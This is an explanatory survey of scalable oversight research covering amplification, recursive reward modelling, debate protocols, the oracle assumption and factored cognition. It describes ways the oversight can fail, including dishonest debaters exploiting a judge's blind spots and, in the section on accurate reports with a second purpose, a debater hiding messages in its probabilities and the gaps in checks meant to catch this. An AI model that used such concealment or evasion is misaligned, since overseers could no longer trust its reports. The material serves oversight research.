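# When Can a Delegate Be Trusted Like an Oracle? Competence Assumptions in Scalable Oversight

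## How oversight schemes hand out subtasks

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot judge directly. Most of these methods split a hard task into subtasks. An *overseer* gives each subtask to a *delegate*, a person or model that returns an answer, and then combines the answers into a verdict. The quality of the verdict depends on how far the overseer can rely on the delegates.

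Developers need such methods because training an AI model requires some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But no single person can set economic policy or manage the security of a large computer network, or even take in enough of the situation to judge whether an AI system is doing it well. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers could in principle wait for the outcome, but they could score very few economic policy decisions if each one required watching several years of growth.

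When judging every result properly would take too long, overseers usually fall back on a proxy that is quicker to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose owner wants a result that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot is rewarded for something easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, and it can earn that reward by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper treats scalable oversight as a matter of stretching limited human attention. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to competence, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The two definitions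 put different demands on a delegate, because a supervisor who is only short of time could check any given answer, though not all of them, while one who lacks the necessary skills may be unable to verify some answers alone, however long they spend.

### Four schemes from 2016 to 2018

*Amplification* means building a stronger question-answerer by letting an overseer consult many copies of a weaker one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example. Someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the weak system replies that it doesn't know. So the overseer asks it easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The overseer compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. This answer relies on the weak system's figures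 being right. If the system had given 36 grams for salt, the overseer would have reported a ratio of more than fifty just as confidently, because nothing in the procedure tests the figure.

Consulting many copies for every question is slow, so amplification usually comes with *distillation*, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow amplified system or to earn reward from it. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, a human H reads a question, asks the model X a subquestion, reads X's answer, repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes a final answer. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers, and the improved X serves as the delegate in the next round. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided, then those that H can answer by splitting them into questions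 X has already learned, and so on. Even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them.

The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, and the software answered questions about the raw facts, such as whether one point links to another, instead of passing them to X. These lowest-level answers were guaranteed to be correct, so the experiments don't show what happens when a delegate can get them wrong.

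HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealisation that dates from January 2016. It consists of a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they too had the machine. The copy inside the machine can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but it defines what one person's judgement would amount to with unlimited help from themselves. Christiano argues that amplification, repeated many times from scratch, converges under mild assumptions on something very like HCH. Every copy that asks for help must use answers it can check only by asking more copies. These copies have no hostile aims and are no less capable than the person who consults them, but they have all of that person's blind spots.

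*Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to evaluation. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score outcomes as the user would, and an agent then trains to earn high scores from it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose doing this in steps, with the agent from each step helping the user to evaluate the next, more capable one. In one of their examples, an agent writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user scores the draft from those reports. The scheme assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. It also relies on these delegates, because the user reads their reports instead of the book. If the plot summary leaves out an incoherent chapter, the draft scores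 too well and the novelist agent learns that incoherent chapters earn high scores. Leike and colleagues add that the reports must together cover everything the user cares about, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent grow into larger ones in the next.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard about passports but not about beaches, whale-watching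 or the price of flights. The scheme uses this single line of argument to represent all the possible ones, on the theory that each side picked its best reply at every turn. For this to work, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and regard as an empirical matter. The judge is also a delegate, with the small subtask of ruling on the last statement, and the scheme assumes that this ruling is correct. It also relies on the debaters to challenge each other's false statements, because any statement left unchallenged is accepted as true.

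Developers can also stack such schemes into *tiered oversight*, a chain in which each level of model or person supervises a more capable level above it. Engels and colleagues (2025) study these chains in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and call them "nested scalable oversight".

Researchers were still actively studying debate in 2026. In theoretical work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge has to read. In experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on 507 people and a range of model judges. However, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production. *How to Have a Sensitive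 Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions what may be the closest example, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and a second model criticises the criticism.

### The caffeine question as a tree

Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, imagine a researcher who wants an AI system to use the published literature to answer whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language. The system should search for studies of caffeine and learning, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. It should then pool the remaining studies with a random-effects model (a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ from study to study) and look into why their results vary.

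The plan has the shape of an upside-down tree:

- Does caffeine improve learning in college students?
  - Which published studies bear on this?
  - Does study 1 belong in the analysis?
    - Is it a randomised trial?
    - Did it measure final exams after at least six weeks?
    - Is it free of clear methodological flaws?
  - Does study 2 belong in the analysis? (and so on for every study)

The question at the top is the *root*. It splits into *subquestions*, some of which split again, down to the *leaves*, which a delegate answers directly. *Aggregation* combines the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them, and the whole structure is a *decomposition tree*. This example has two aggregation steps with different rules. A study enters the analysis only if all three of its leaves are answered "yes", so a single "no" excludes it. The statistical pooling is less sensitive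 to a single wrong answer, since one study among many usually shifts the result only a little. Li and colleagues require any aggregation rule to produce the correct answer when the answers to the subquestions are correct, but the damage from a wrong answer depends on the rule.

The leaves differ in kind as well. Some, such as how long a trial ran, can be answered by anyone who can read the paper, while others, such as whether a flaw is "clear", require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and Irving have the second kind in mind when they model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query of a given kind in one step. Which questions count as leaves also depends on who is answering. A statistician might judge a study's methods at a glance, while a student would need separate questions about how the trial assigned students to groups, how many dropped out, and whether the examiners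 knew who had taken caffeine.

### What trusted leaves would save

Suppose the search finds 99 studies. Applying the three tests to each gives 297 leaves, 99 of which are judgements about flaws. If an expert needs two hours to look for flaws in one study, which is a plausible guess, the flaw checks alone take 198 hours, or about five working weeks, and produce a training signal for one answer to one question. A language model could instead predict the expert's judgement of each study, but Brown-Cohen and Irving see no obvious reason to trust the predictions unless someone checks every one, which would again take about five weeks.

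The *oracle assumption* is that the overseer may use each delegate's answer as if an ideal oracle had given it. In a review of studies, for example, the overseer can accept a delegate's list of admitted studies without checking it, run the statistics and reach a verdict the same afternoon. The assumption saves the overseer more work in deeper trees. If every question splits ten ways and the splitting goes three levels down, the tree has 1,000 leaves, but the overseer at the root reads only ten answers.

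Debate reduces the number of checks in a different way. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's basic protocol, one AI system writes out the entire execution of the plan, including a predicted human answer for every judgement call. Its opponent points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, using at most one query to human judgement, and the result decides the debate. This replaces the 99 flaw checks with one, provided the opponent can find the bad step.

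Li and colleagues show that the opponent can sometimes manage without knowing where the bad step is. They consider a claim that counts as true if a majority of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice asserts that 66 of 99 papers qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are lies. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a lie, and ten random picks will miss them all only about one time in twenty. The opponent may have to check more papers when the margin is smaller. If Alice asserts that exactly 50 papers qualify, one false assertion is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50. In either case, a human still has to judge the chosen paper correctly, because debate reduces the number of leaves a human must answer but assumes that those answers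 are true.

Delegation can fail even when the delegate is *benign*, meaning that it is not working against the overseer. The task may not divide into subtasks. The caffeine question divides easily because a researcher could write the plan in advance, but it is much less clear what the leaves would be for a question like "is this a promising theory of memory?" Even if the task does divide, a delegate who sees only one study may lack the context to notice that another paper reports the same students. Delegates also make random errors, and 297 leaves give them many chances to do so. Other errors are systematic. A delegate who doesn't recognise a certain statistical mistake will pass every study that contains it, however often the overseer asks again, and a dishonest debater who has noticed this can steer the argument towards those studies. Sometimes both debaters know that a long argument contains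 a flaw but neither can find it, which researchers call an *obfuscated argument*. The delegate may also be weaker than the system whose work it judges, and so read a flawed analysis in full without finding the flaw.

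## What it means to treat a delegate as an oracle

An overseer can call a delegate's answer wrong by more than one standard. Suppose the examiners in study 12 of the caffeine review knew which students had taken caffeine, and the only sign of this flaw is a line in an appendix. An expert delegate with two hours reads the main text and reports no clear flaw. With a week, the appendix and a colleague to argue with, the expert would have found the line and rejected the study. The delegate's *actual answer*, given under the conditions of the job, is "no flaw". Their *reflective judgement*, which they would reach after unlimited help and thought, is "flaw". The *truth* agrees with the reflective judgement here, but the two can differ. If the researchers had left the lapse out of the paper, no amount of reflection on the paper would reveal it.

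Carro and colleagues measured some of these gaps by asking human judges about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for expertise, before and after a debate. The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 per cent to 57.61 per cent, but more than four in ten answers were still wrong. One debate is also far less than unlimited help, so we cannot infer from the experiment what these people's reflective judgement would have been.

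Truth doesn't work as the standard for every leaf of a decomposition tree. For example, there may be no fact about whether a flaw is "clear" beyond what careful people would conclude. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore aim for something close to reflective judgement, meaning that supervision should create the same incentives as unlimited human judgement would.

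Reflective judgement is hard to define, though. HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one person, is an attempt to define it exactly, but it may not pick out a single answer. A reader commenting on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that HCH is defined as a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself, and that there are probably many such states, some of them strange. For example, a person might pass a hard yes-or-no question to the machine unchanged and repeat its answer. A machine that answers "yes" would imitate this person perfectly, and so would one that answers "no".

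People also disagree with each other. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The paper's counterexample is deciding how much weight to give an experiment on one model when judging whether a different AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Experts may well disagree about this, in which case the reflective judgement depends on which expert is asked.

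### What an ideal oracle would be like

In complexity theory, an oracle is a function. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as one that takes a question written as a string of binary digits and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Even a function that answers every question wrongly can be an oracle, because the definition does not require correctness, the property an overseer cares about most.

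An oracle is a function, so it always returns the same answer to the same string. But a rephrased question is a different string, so an oracle could answer "yes" to both "Is this study sound?" and "Is this study flawed?" An ideal delegate would also be consistent across related questions.

An oracle also needs no further context, because the function depends only on the string. In practice, whoever writes the question has to include everything that matters. When the material is too large for that, Irving and colleagues let the debaters show the judge small pieces of it, provided that nobody can fake them. The judge needs this evidence because two debaters can't usefully argue about, for example, whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

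A yes-or-no function cannot decline to answer, whereas an ideal delegate would know the limits of its knowledge. Brown-Cohen and Irving add "I don't know" as a third possible reply in a later model, which has a second oracle for the AI systems' own heuristics. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, a debater may plead ignorance but must win the argument that the plea is justified. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game with best play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game will run too long to settle. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to finish quickly and Alice trying to hold out, and Bob refutes her if he wins within the 100 moves. An overseer would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but might miss a case where Alice should have pleaded ignorance and didn't.

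The last property is that a function has no aims. A person or a trained model may have many, and even good ones can keep it from answering the question it was asked. For example, a delegate who cares about the world may be asked to check a footnote, decide that the overseer urgently needs to hear about something else, and report that instead.

### Competent and benign

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of Robert Moses, a delegate who was highly competent but not benign. Moses never held elected office in New York, but he drafted laws for the state legislature and put a few key phrases in them that gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed those bills are a fair example of the reverse, since they were not plotting against their own legislature but could not see how much power they were giving him.

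More time, context and assistance would have helped the legislators read the bills, but would also have helped Moses write worse ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose countering a delegate like Moses with an opponent who knows the law as well as he does and gains by exposing him.

In debate, the debaters must be competent, because they have to predict what a human would say about any step of an argument. They need not be benign, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in their 2024 conference version that the model does not assume debaters report those predictions honestly. The judge must be benign, but needs competence only to answer the one small question that the debate leaves open.

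### The judge as an algorithm

In the earliest formal model of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computation and asked how much such a judge could settle.

H alone can settle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater may offer an answer for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. With two debaters, Alice wins on question q if she can make a statement x such that H rules for her whatever reply y Bob gives, in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle the problems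 in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes is one of their examples. Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits it in the same way, and after a hundred rounds one number is left. The judge does some additions and subtractions along the way, then tests whether that number is prime. Counting directly would mean checking about 10³⁰ numbers.

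By the theorem, one can *choose* a judge for each problem in PSPACE so that optimal debate gives the right answer. Developers cannot choose H this way, because the judges available to them are people and existing models. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether humans are above the ability threshold at which debate starts to work. One of their worries is that a judge may be able to follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. This limit does not hurt the algorithm, which can check each group of three and then look at the outcome, but a person who sees only fragments may make more mistakes.

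### Human judgement as a black box

Unlimited debaters are also a problem, because the honest one might need a brute-force search that no real model could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limited the honest debater's computation. They also stopped treating the judge's standard as an algorithm, since nobody can write down the code of human judgement, and treated it as an oracle, written H as before. This ruled out some well-known tools, such as the PCP theorem, which lets a checker test a suitably encoded proof by reading three bits of it but fails for computations that may consult an oracle. Setting two debaters against each other recovers much of the lost efficiency.

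In this model a plan M, such as the caffeine review, is a sequence of T steps, some of which ask H a question. Alice claims that the plan's result is "yes" and Bob disputes it. If H is *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same reply to the same question, the debate follows the basic protocol. Alice writes out all T steps, including her predictions of the human answers. Bob then names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on, so that the judge can check that step without reading anything else. The judge works out a mechanical step, such as adding two numbers, without asking anyone, and consults a real person only if the step is a judgement call.

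The honest side wins whichever answer the plan gives, and extra computing power does not help the liar. If the plan gives "yes", Alice writes the true transcript, and any step Bob names will pass the judge's check. If the plan gives "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an error. Bob runs the plan himself and names the first entry where Alice's transcript differs from his. Everything before that entry matches, so the error lies in that step and the judge's check exposes it. Each debater runs the plan about once, and the judge needs at most one human answer, however many steps the plan has.

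The debaters predict H's answers to their own queries, so only the judge's query takes a person's time. After training, that query is no longer sent either, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

The verdict now depends on one human answer, which can be wrong in two ways. The person may slip and give an answer they would not normally give. An honest Alice then loses a debate she should have won, or a dishonest one is rewarded for her lie, and the procedure cannot catch the mistake because the judge checks nothing else. Alternatively, the person may be reliably mistaken, like an expert who never reads appendices. Both debaters know this person's habits and predict the mistaken answer. An honest Alice has to write it into her transcript, because a step counts as correct if it matches what the person would say. The debate then does what the theorem guarantees and returns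 the verdict that the plan gives with that person's errors built in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the judge's oracle will probably be flawed in practice, and leave open what debate can still verify when H is wrong about some questions.

Their main theorem allows for people whose answers vary from one day to the next. It uses a *stochastic* H, whose reply to each query is an independent random draw. At each judgement call Alice now states a probability, such as a three-quarters chance that a rater will find a clear flaw in study 12. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides which answer goes into the transcript, so neither debater can rig the draw. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure. Being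 right here means predicting how the raters will divide, since the model contains no further fact about whether study 12 is clearly flawed.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long plan, so the theorem requires the plan to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the chance of a "yes" shifts by a small amount on every query, the chance that the whole plan returns "yes" shifts by at most K times as much. A plan that requires 99 yeses can have a K of about 99. If the chance of each yes drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of getting all 99 drops by more than nine percentage points.

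The number of human answers that the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the plan, so for a fixed K it is constant, though it may be enormous. In the published protocol the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K. For K = 1, this is about 20 million replies to the same question. Such constants usually reflect what is convenient in a proof, and the version verified with the proof checker Lean has different ones. Even so, "a constant number of human judgements" does not mean "a few" here. In the stochastic case, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least three debates in five, which repetition and a majority vote can improve.

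### Right by definition

A more general notation from 2025 covers both kinds of oracle. It writes human judgement as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. M is the full procedure that debate is meant to shortcut. It specifies how to split a question, when to consult the human, whether to hear counterarguments and how to train the judges. Its result is worth having only if *M(H) is safe*.

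The theorems guarantee that an honest debater can make the debate return what M would return with H answering the questions. Calling human judgement the oracle makes the delegate right by definition, because a correct step is defined as one that agrees with H. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, likewise observe that formal work on debate treats human judgements "as defining what is correct". Whether real people's judgement is good enough then becomes part of the claim that M(H) is safe. M must ask often enough to average out noise in H's answers, and where H is reliably wrong, M must reach its conclusion through other questions that H answers well. This is a lot to expect of a plan like the caffeine review. A more realistic approach starts with a plan that would be safe if H made no errors, then adds protection that works as long as H is wrong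 on no more than a certain share of questions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly lists this requirement among its assumptions as "good human input", meaning that human answers, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that reach human judges. This is an assumption about people, so no theorem about debate can establish it.

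Zhang and colleagues instead separate whether a claim is true from whether a human judges it to be true. In their model, every claim is either true or false, but neither the language model defending it nor the human reviewing it can look up which. The human checks one detail at a time, may make mistakes, and accepts the claim after enough checks pass. Anyone using the scheme must specify, for each round, how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. The first figure is easy to calculate for a conference schedule with 50 speaker and room requirements, because checking one requirement at random will expose a conflicting schedule at least one time in 50.

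With those figures, Zhang and colleagues can bound the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the AI uses. They can also guarantee a true claim some chance of acceptance, but that guaranteed chance falls as the number of checks grows. If each round goes right 98 per cent of the time, a true claim that must survive 30 rounds is guaranteed only about a 55 per cent chance. Their simulations used language models on both sides, so they don't estimate how often people get checks wrong. Their formal model also leaves out statements without a definite truth value, which may exclude "is this flaw clear?" The oracle models can handle such questions, but only by leaving no way for the human's answer to be wrong.

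### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) counts bits instead of human answers. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of deciding correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the problem, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then one bit each for the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

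No debate could do much better, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about 2ᵏ different places in the material. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. The paper's main theorem is that when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is roughly PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. These are also all the problems that debate can decide efficiently, so having the judge read so few bits does not reduce what debate can decide.

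These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads. If a judge who reads only 23 bits gets one digit of the gate's name wrong, they will look up a gate that nobody disputed, probably find it in order, and rule for Alice even though her lie is somewhere else. A judge who read the whole transcript might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Accurate reports with a second purpose

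*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use a debate for its own aim even when the humans answer correctly, the judge reads accurately and the right side wins. In a hypothetical example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, but it also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Plenty of accurate evidence shows that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater picks the evidence that also hints at poor maintenance.

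They give a cleaner example from search. A list has several marked entries, and the task is to return any one of them. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and which half is a secret. A program that checks entries at random until it finds a marked one always returns a correct answer, but that answer also hints at the secret, because it comes from the secret half three times out of four. A program with access to the secret can strengthen the hint by checking that half more often, and its answers will still all be correct.

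In the stochastic protocol, Alice can hide a message in her probabilities. Bob objects only when a figure is off by more than a certain tolerance, so she can signal one of two things by shifting every figure slightly up or every figure slightly down. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shift stays below 1/(16d), with d as before, her chance of winning stays within about one and a half percentage points of the plan's own chance of returning "yes". The information she passes on grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until the judge could work out the whole message. For K = 1, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, and she would need about six million steps to get most of the message across. No human would read through that many steps, but an AI system's record of a long computation could contain them. The paper has no experiments with people or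 language models, so it is unknown how much a real debater could convey. A debater arguing in ordinary language would have far more ways to choose among true statements than this model allows.

An overseer who required only correctness would have to accept this debater as an ideal oracle, because its reports are accurate enough to survive any challenge the protocol permits. But the debater has its own aims.

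Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Bob can also object that Alice's figures have leaned in the same direction over the last W steps. Averaging makes a steady lean easier to detect, and with a window of 10,000 steps the check can detect a lean about a hundred times smaller than a single-step check could. In the case they analyse, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five, while an Alice whose lean is large enough for the window to detect wins at most once in 150. However, the judge has to audit the whole window instead of one step, so debate saves the judge less work. The check would also miss a debater who alternated the direction of the lean in a prearranged pattern, or one who reported every probability exactly and sent the message through the choice of evidence, as in the bridge example.

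## Whether hard questions break down into parts a delegate can handle

The theorems about debate start from a plan that someone has already written. Writing one was easy for the caffeine review, but many questions that overseers care about come without a plan. Oversight then depends on the bolder claim that enough limited delegates, suitably organised, can answer anything a stronger system can.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to show the appeal of this claim. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts and do calculations, but not to answer a question about supersymmetry if they have never studied physics. Now suppose they can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each but reply instantly. This adds 25 hours of work. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the total is about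 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a third level brings it to over a century. But nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes, and it isn't obvious that a century of work done in such small pieces can achieve as much as a century of ordinary work.

### What amplification can reach

Christiano made the claim more precise in 2016. A *policy* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as a question-answering system. People amplify a policy A into a better one, A⁺, by using copies of A, and they may add their own thinking and any other tools. In his set-up, A runs in one second and the people have a day. He defines "better" by preference, so A ⪰ B means we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we expect to arise.

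Let 𝒜 be the class of policies efficient enough to run in practice, for example those that a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from A to C in which each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before. The natural starting point is the trivial policy, which always outputs nothing and so leaves people to do everything themselves. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from it.

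An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a lower and a higher part, such that nobody can amplify a policy in the lower part into one at least as good as any policy in the higher part. Whenever some policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction. Its lower part contains the starting policy and everything reachable from it, and its higher part contains the rest. If someone could amplify a policy in the lower part into one at least as good as a policy in the higher part, that higher policy would be reachable too, which contradicts the division. Christiano hoped that researchers would search for obstructions and for better ways to amplify at the same time, until the two searches met.

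Amplification from the trivial policy builds only on what a person can do in a day. In the first round a person works alone, and in the second a person works with help from the first round's policy. Each later round is equivalent to a larger arrangement of people who each work for a day. If no such arrangement can do a task, amplification can't produce a policy that does it.

### Two hard cases

Christiano's proof that obstructions can exist uses a strange kind of expertise. Suppose one person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to find the value of f for a string is to read the string to this person at one digit per second and have them give the value.

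If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can read the person a string of more than N digits. For a one-day procedure, N is 86,400. If a policy depends only on the values of f for strings up to this length, the amplified policy does too, because the person's own contribution depends only on those values. The value for a string of 86,401 digits is an independent coin flip, so even a billion copies of the person, each with a day to work, could do no better than guess it. Allowing two days would only raise the maximum length to 172,800 digits.

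The example works because the person can't write down their state of mind after 86,400 digits. If they could, the next copy could carry on from the notes. Real expertise may sometimes be like f in this way. For example, an editor's verdict on a long novel might depend on having read all of it, in a way that chapter notes can't reproduce.

How much this obstruction matters depends on what f encodes. If f encodes random bits, nobody needs it. If it encodes details of human values that take more than a day to learn, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an AI system with only a basic understanding of people could still avoid doing terrible things, stay under human control and learn the rest later. The bad case is when f encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because systems that know f could then outcompete the amplified one.

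His other case is more natural, but nobody has proved it impossible. People who have one day each and have never met calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Probably none of them can understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who must still explain the theory correctly. Unlike f, general relativity has plenty of structure to divide up, and people do learn it one lesson at a time. But an ordinary learner reaches chapter ten after working through the first nine, while the person who starts chapter ten in the tree has only notes from strangers and a day to read them. A language model used as a delegate today already knows general relativity, so the example is best read as standing for any idea too large for a single delegate to master within its limits.

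### The factored cognition hypothesis

In a May 2018 talk, Ought divided the *factored cognition hypothesis* into two claims. The first is that a tree of short tasks can recover the ability of one human working over time, for essentially all important tasks. The second is that, if it can, a large enough tree will match or beat every other systematic approach to solving problems.

In this version, each person works in a separate workspace, which holds a question, a scratchpad and the answers to any subquestions they ask. They have about 15 minutes and know nothing else about the project. They can pass each other *pointers*, which are references to material too large to include, so that someone can ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car without pasting in the novel. Many steps resemble computer programming. For example, a person might apply an instruction to every item on a list without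 knowing what the instruction is for.

A tree like this can run any algorithm, so Ought reasoned that if it fails at some problem, it fails because people working in short tasks couldn't come up with the right program. Finding the program can be harder than running it. Suppose the task is to say whether two sentences contradict each other. People who speak the language can just answer, but if none of the workers speak it, they have to work out the meaning of each sentence from its parts, for example by considering every possible pair of phrases. Ought concedes in the talk that getting this decomposition right is much harder than the original task.

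The talk's candidate for a very hard problem is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. By then, a normal reader has solved dozens of easier exercises and picked up concepts and hunches, which a tree has to replace with something explicit. Ought suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed statements of what each sentence means, and then working out which statements follow from which. As Ought acknowledged in the talk, this resembles the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which tried to write intelligence out as explicit rules. The hoped-for advantage was that a tree could use methods that require exponential computation, because developers would later distil the tree into a fast model and never run it in full.

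People in the tree can also "go meta". Instead of splitting a question themselves, they first ask what approach would work, then ask someone to carry it out. With a large enough budget, the question of which approach to use can get its own tree, so the quality of the split no longer depends on what one person thinks of in 15 minutes.

Some recent evidence suggests that models can learn to find good splits. *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* argues that language models can probably already generate correct decompositions and mainly need training to choose them. In a test it reports, a small model that could call itself on parts of a text had to retrieve eight hidden items from a million tokens (fragments of words). The model solved almost none of these tasks at first. After reinforcement learning on a much easier version, with one item and 32,000 tokens, it solved all of the original tasks,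 having found the decomposition through its own attempts. However, searching a long text divides about as cleanly as the caffeine review, so the result is encouraging about finding a good split where one exists but provides little evidence about cases like general relativity.

### Knowing whatever the computation knows

A tree that answers hard questions well may still be a poor overseer. If the model it supervises has information that the tree lacks, the model could use it to get a harmful plan approved. Christiano therefore proposed a stricter requirement, *universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation C that it examines, and as every part of C. The system may use more computation than C, but ideally only slightly more.

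"Well informed" is hard to define. It can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact can make some beliefs worse. For example, someone who learns that a study was randomised will trust it more, and the study may happen to be wrong. Christiano's definition instead asks whom an onlooker would believe. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the tree's estimates, 𝔼² for the computation's and 𝔼 for the onlooker's. The tree *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

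𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose X is the effect of caffeine on exam marks, and the tree estimates two points while the model estimates five. Someone who hears both estimates should still expect two, because the tree's estimate already takes into account all the information behind the model's. Similarly, if the model proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would work, the tree's assessment must account for the backdoor.

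Few computations store their beliefs in a list, so the tree has to match whatever beliefs could reasonably be read into C. Christiano considers a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program contains a lot of information about them, which the tree would have to recover from the positions of atoms. He hopes that finding the right translation is not much harder than finding the simulation was. Neural networks raise the same problem, because training selects whatever works, including methods that nobody has a name for. A universal overseer can't ignore such a method just because it seems opaque.

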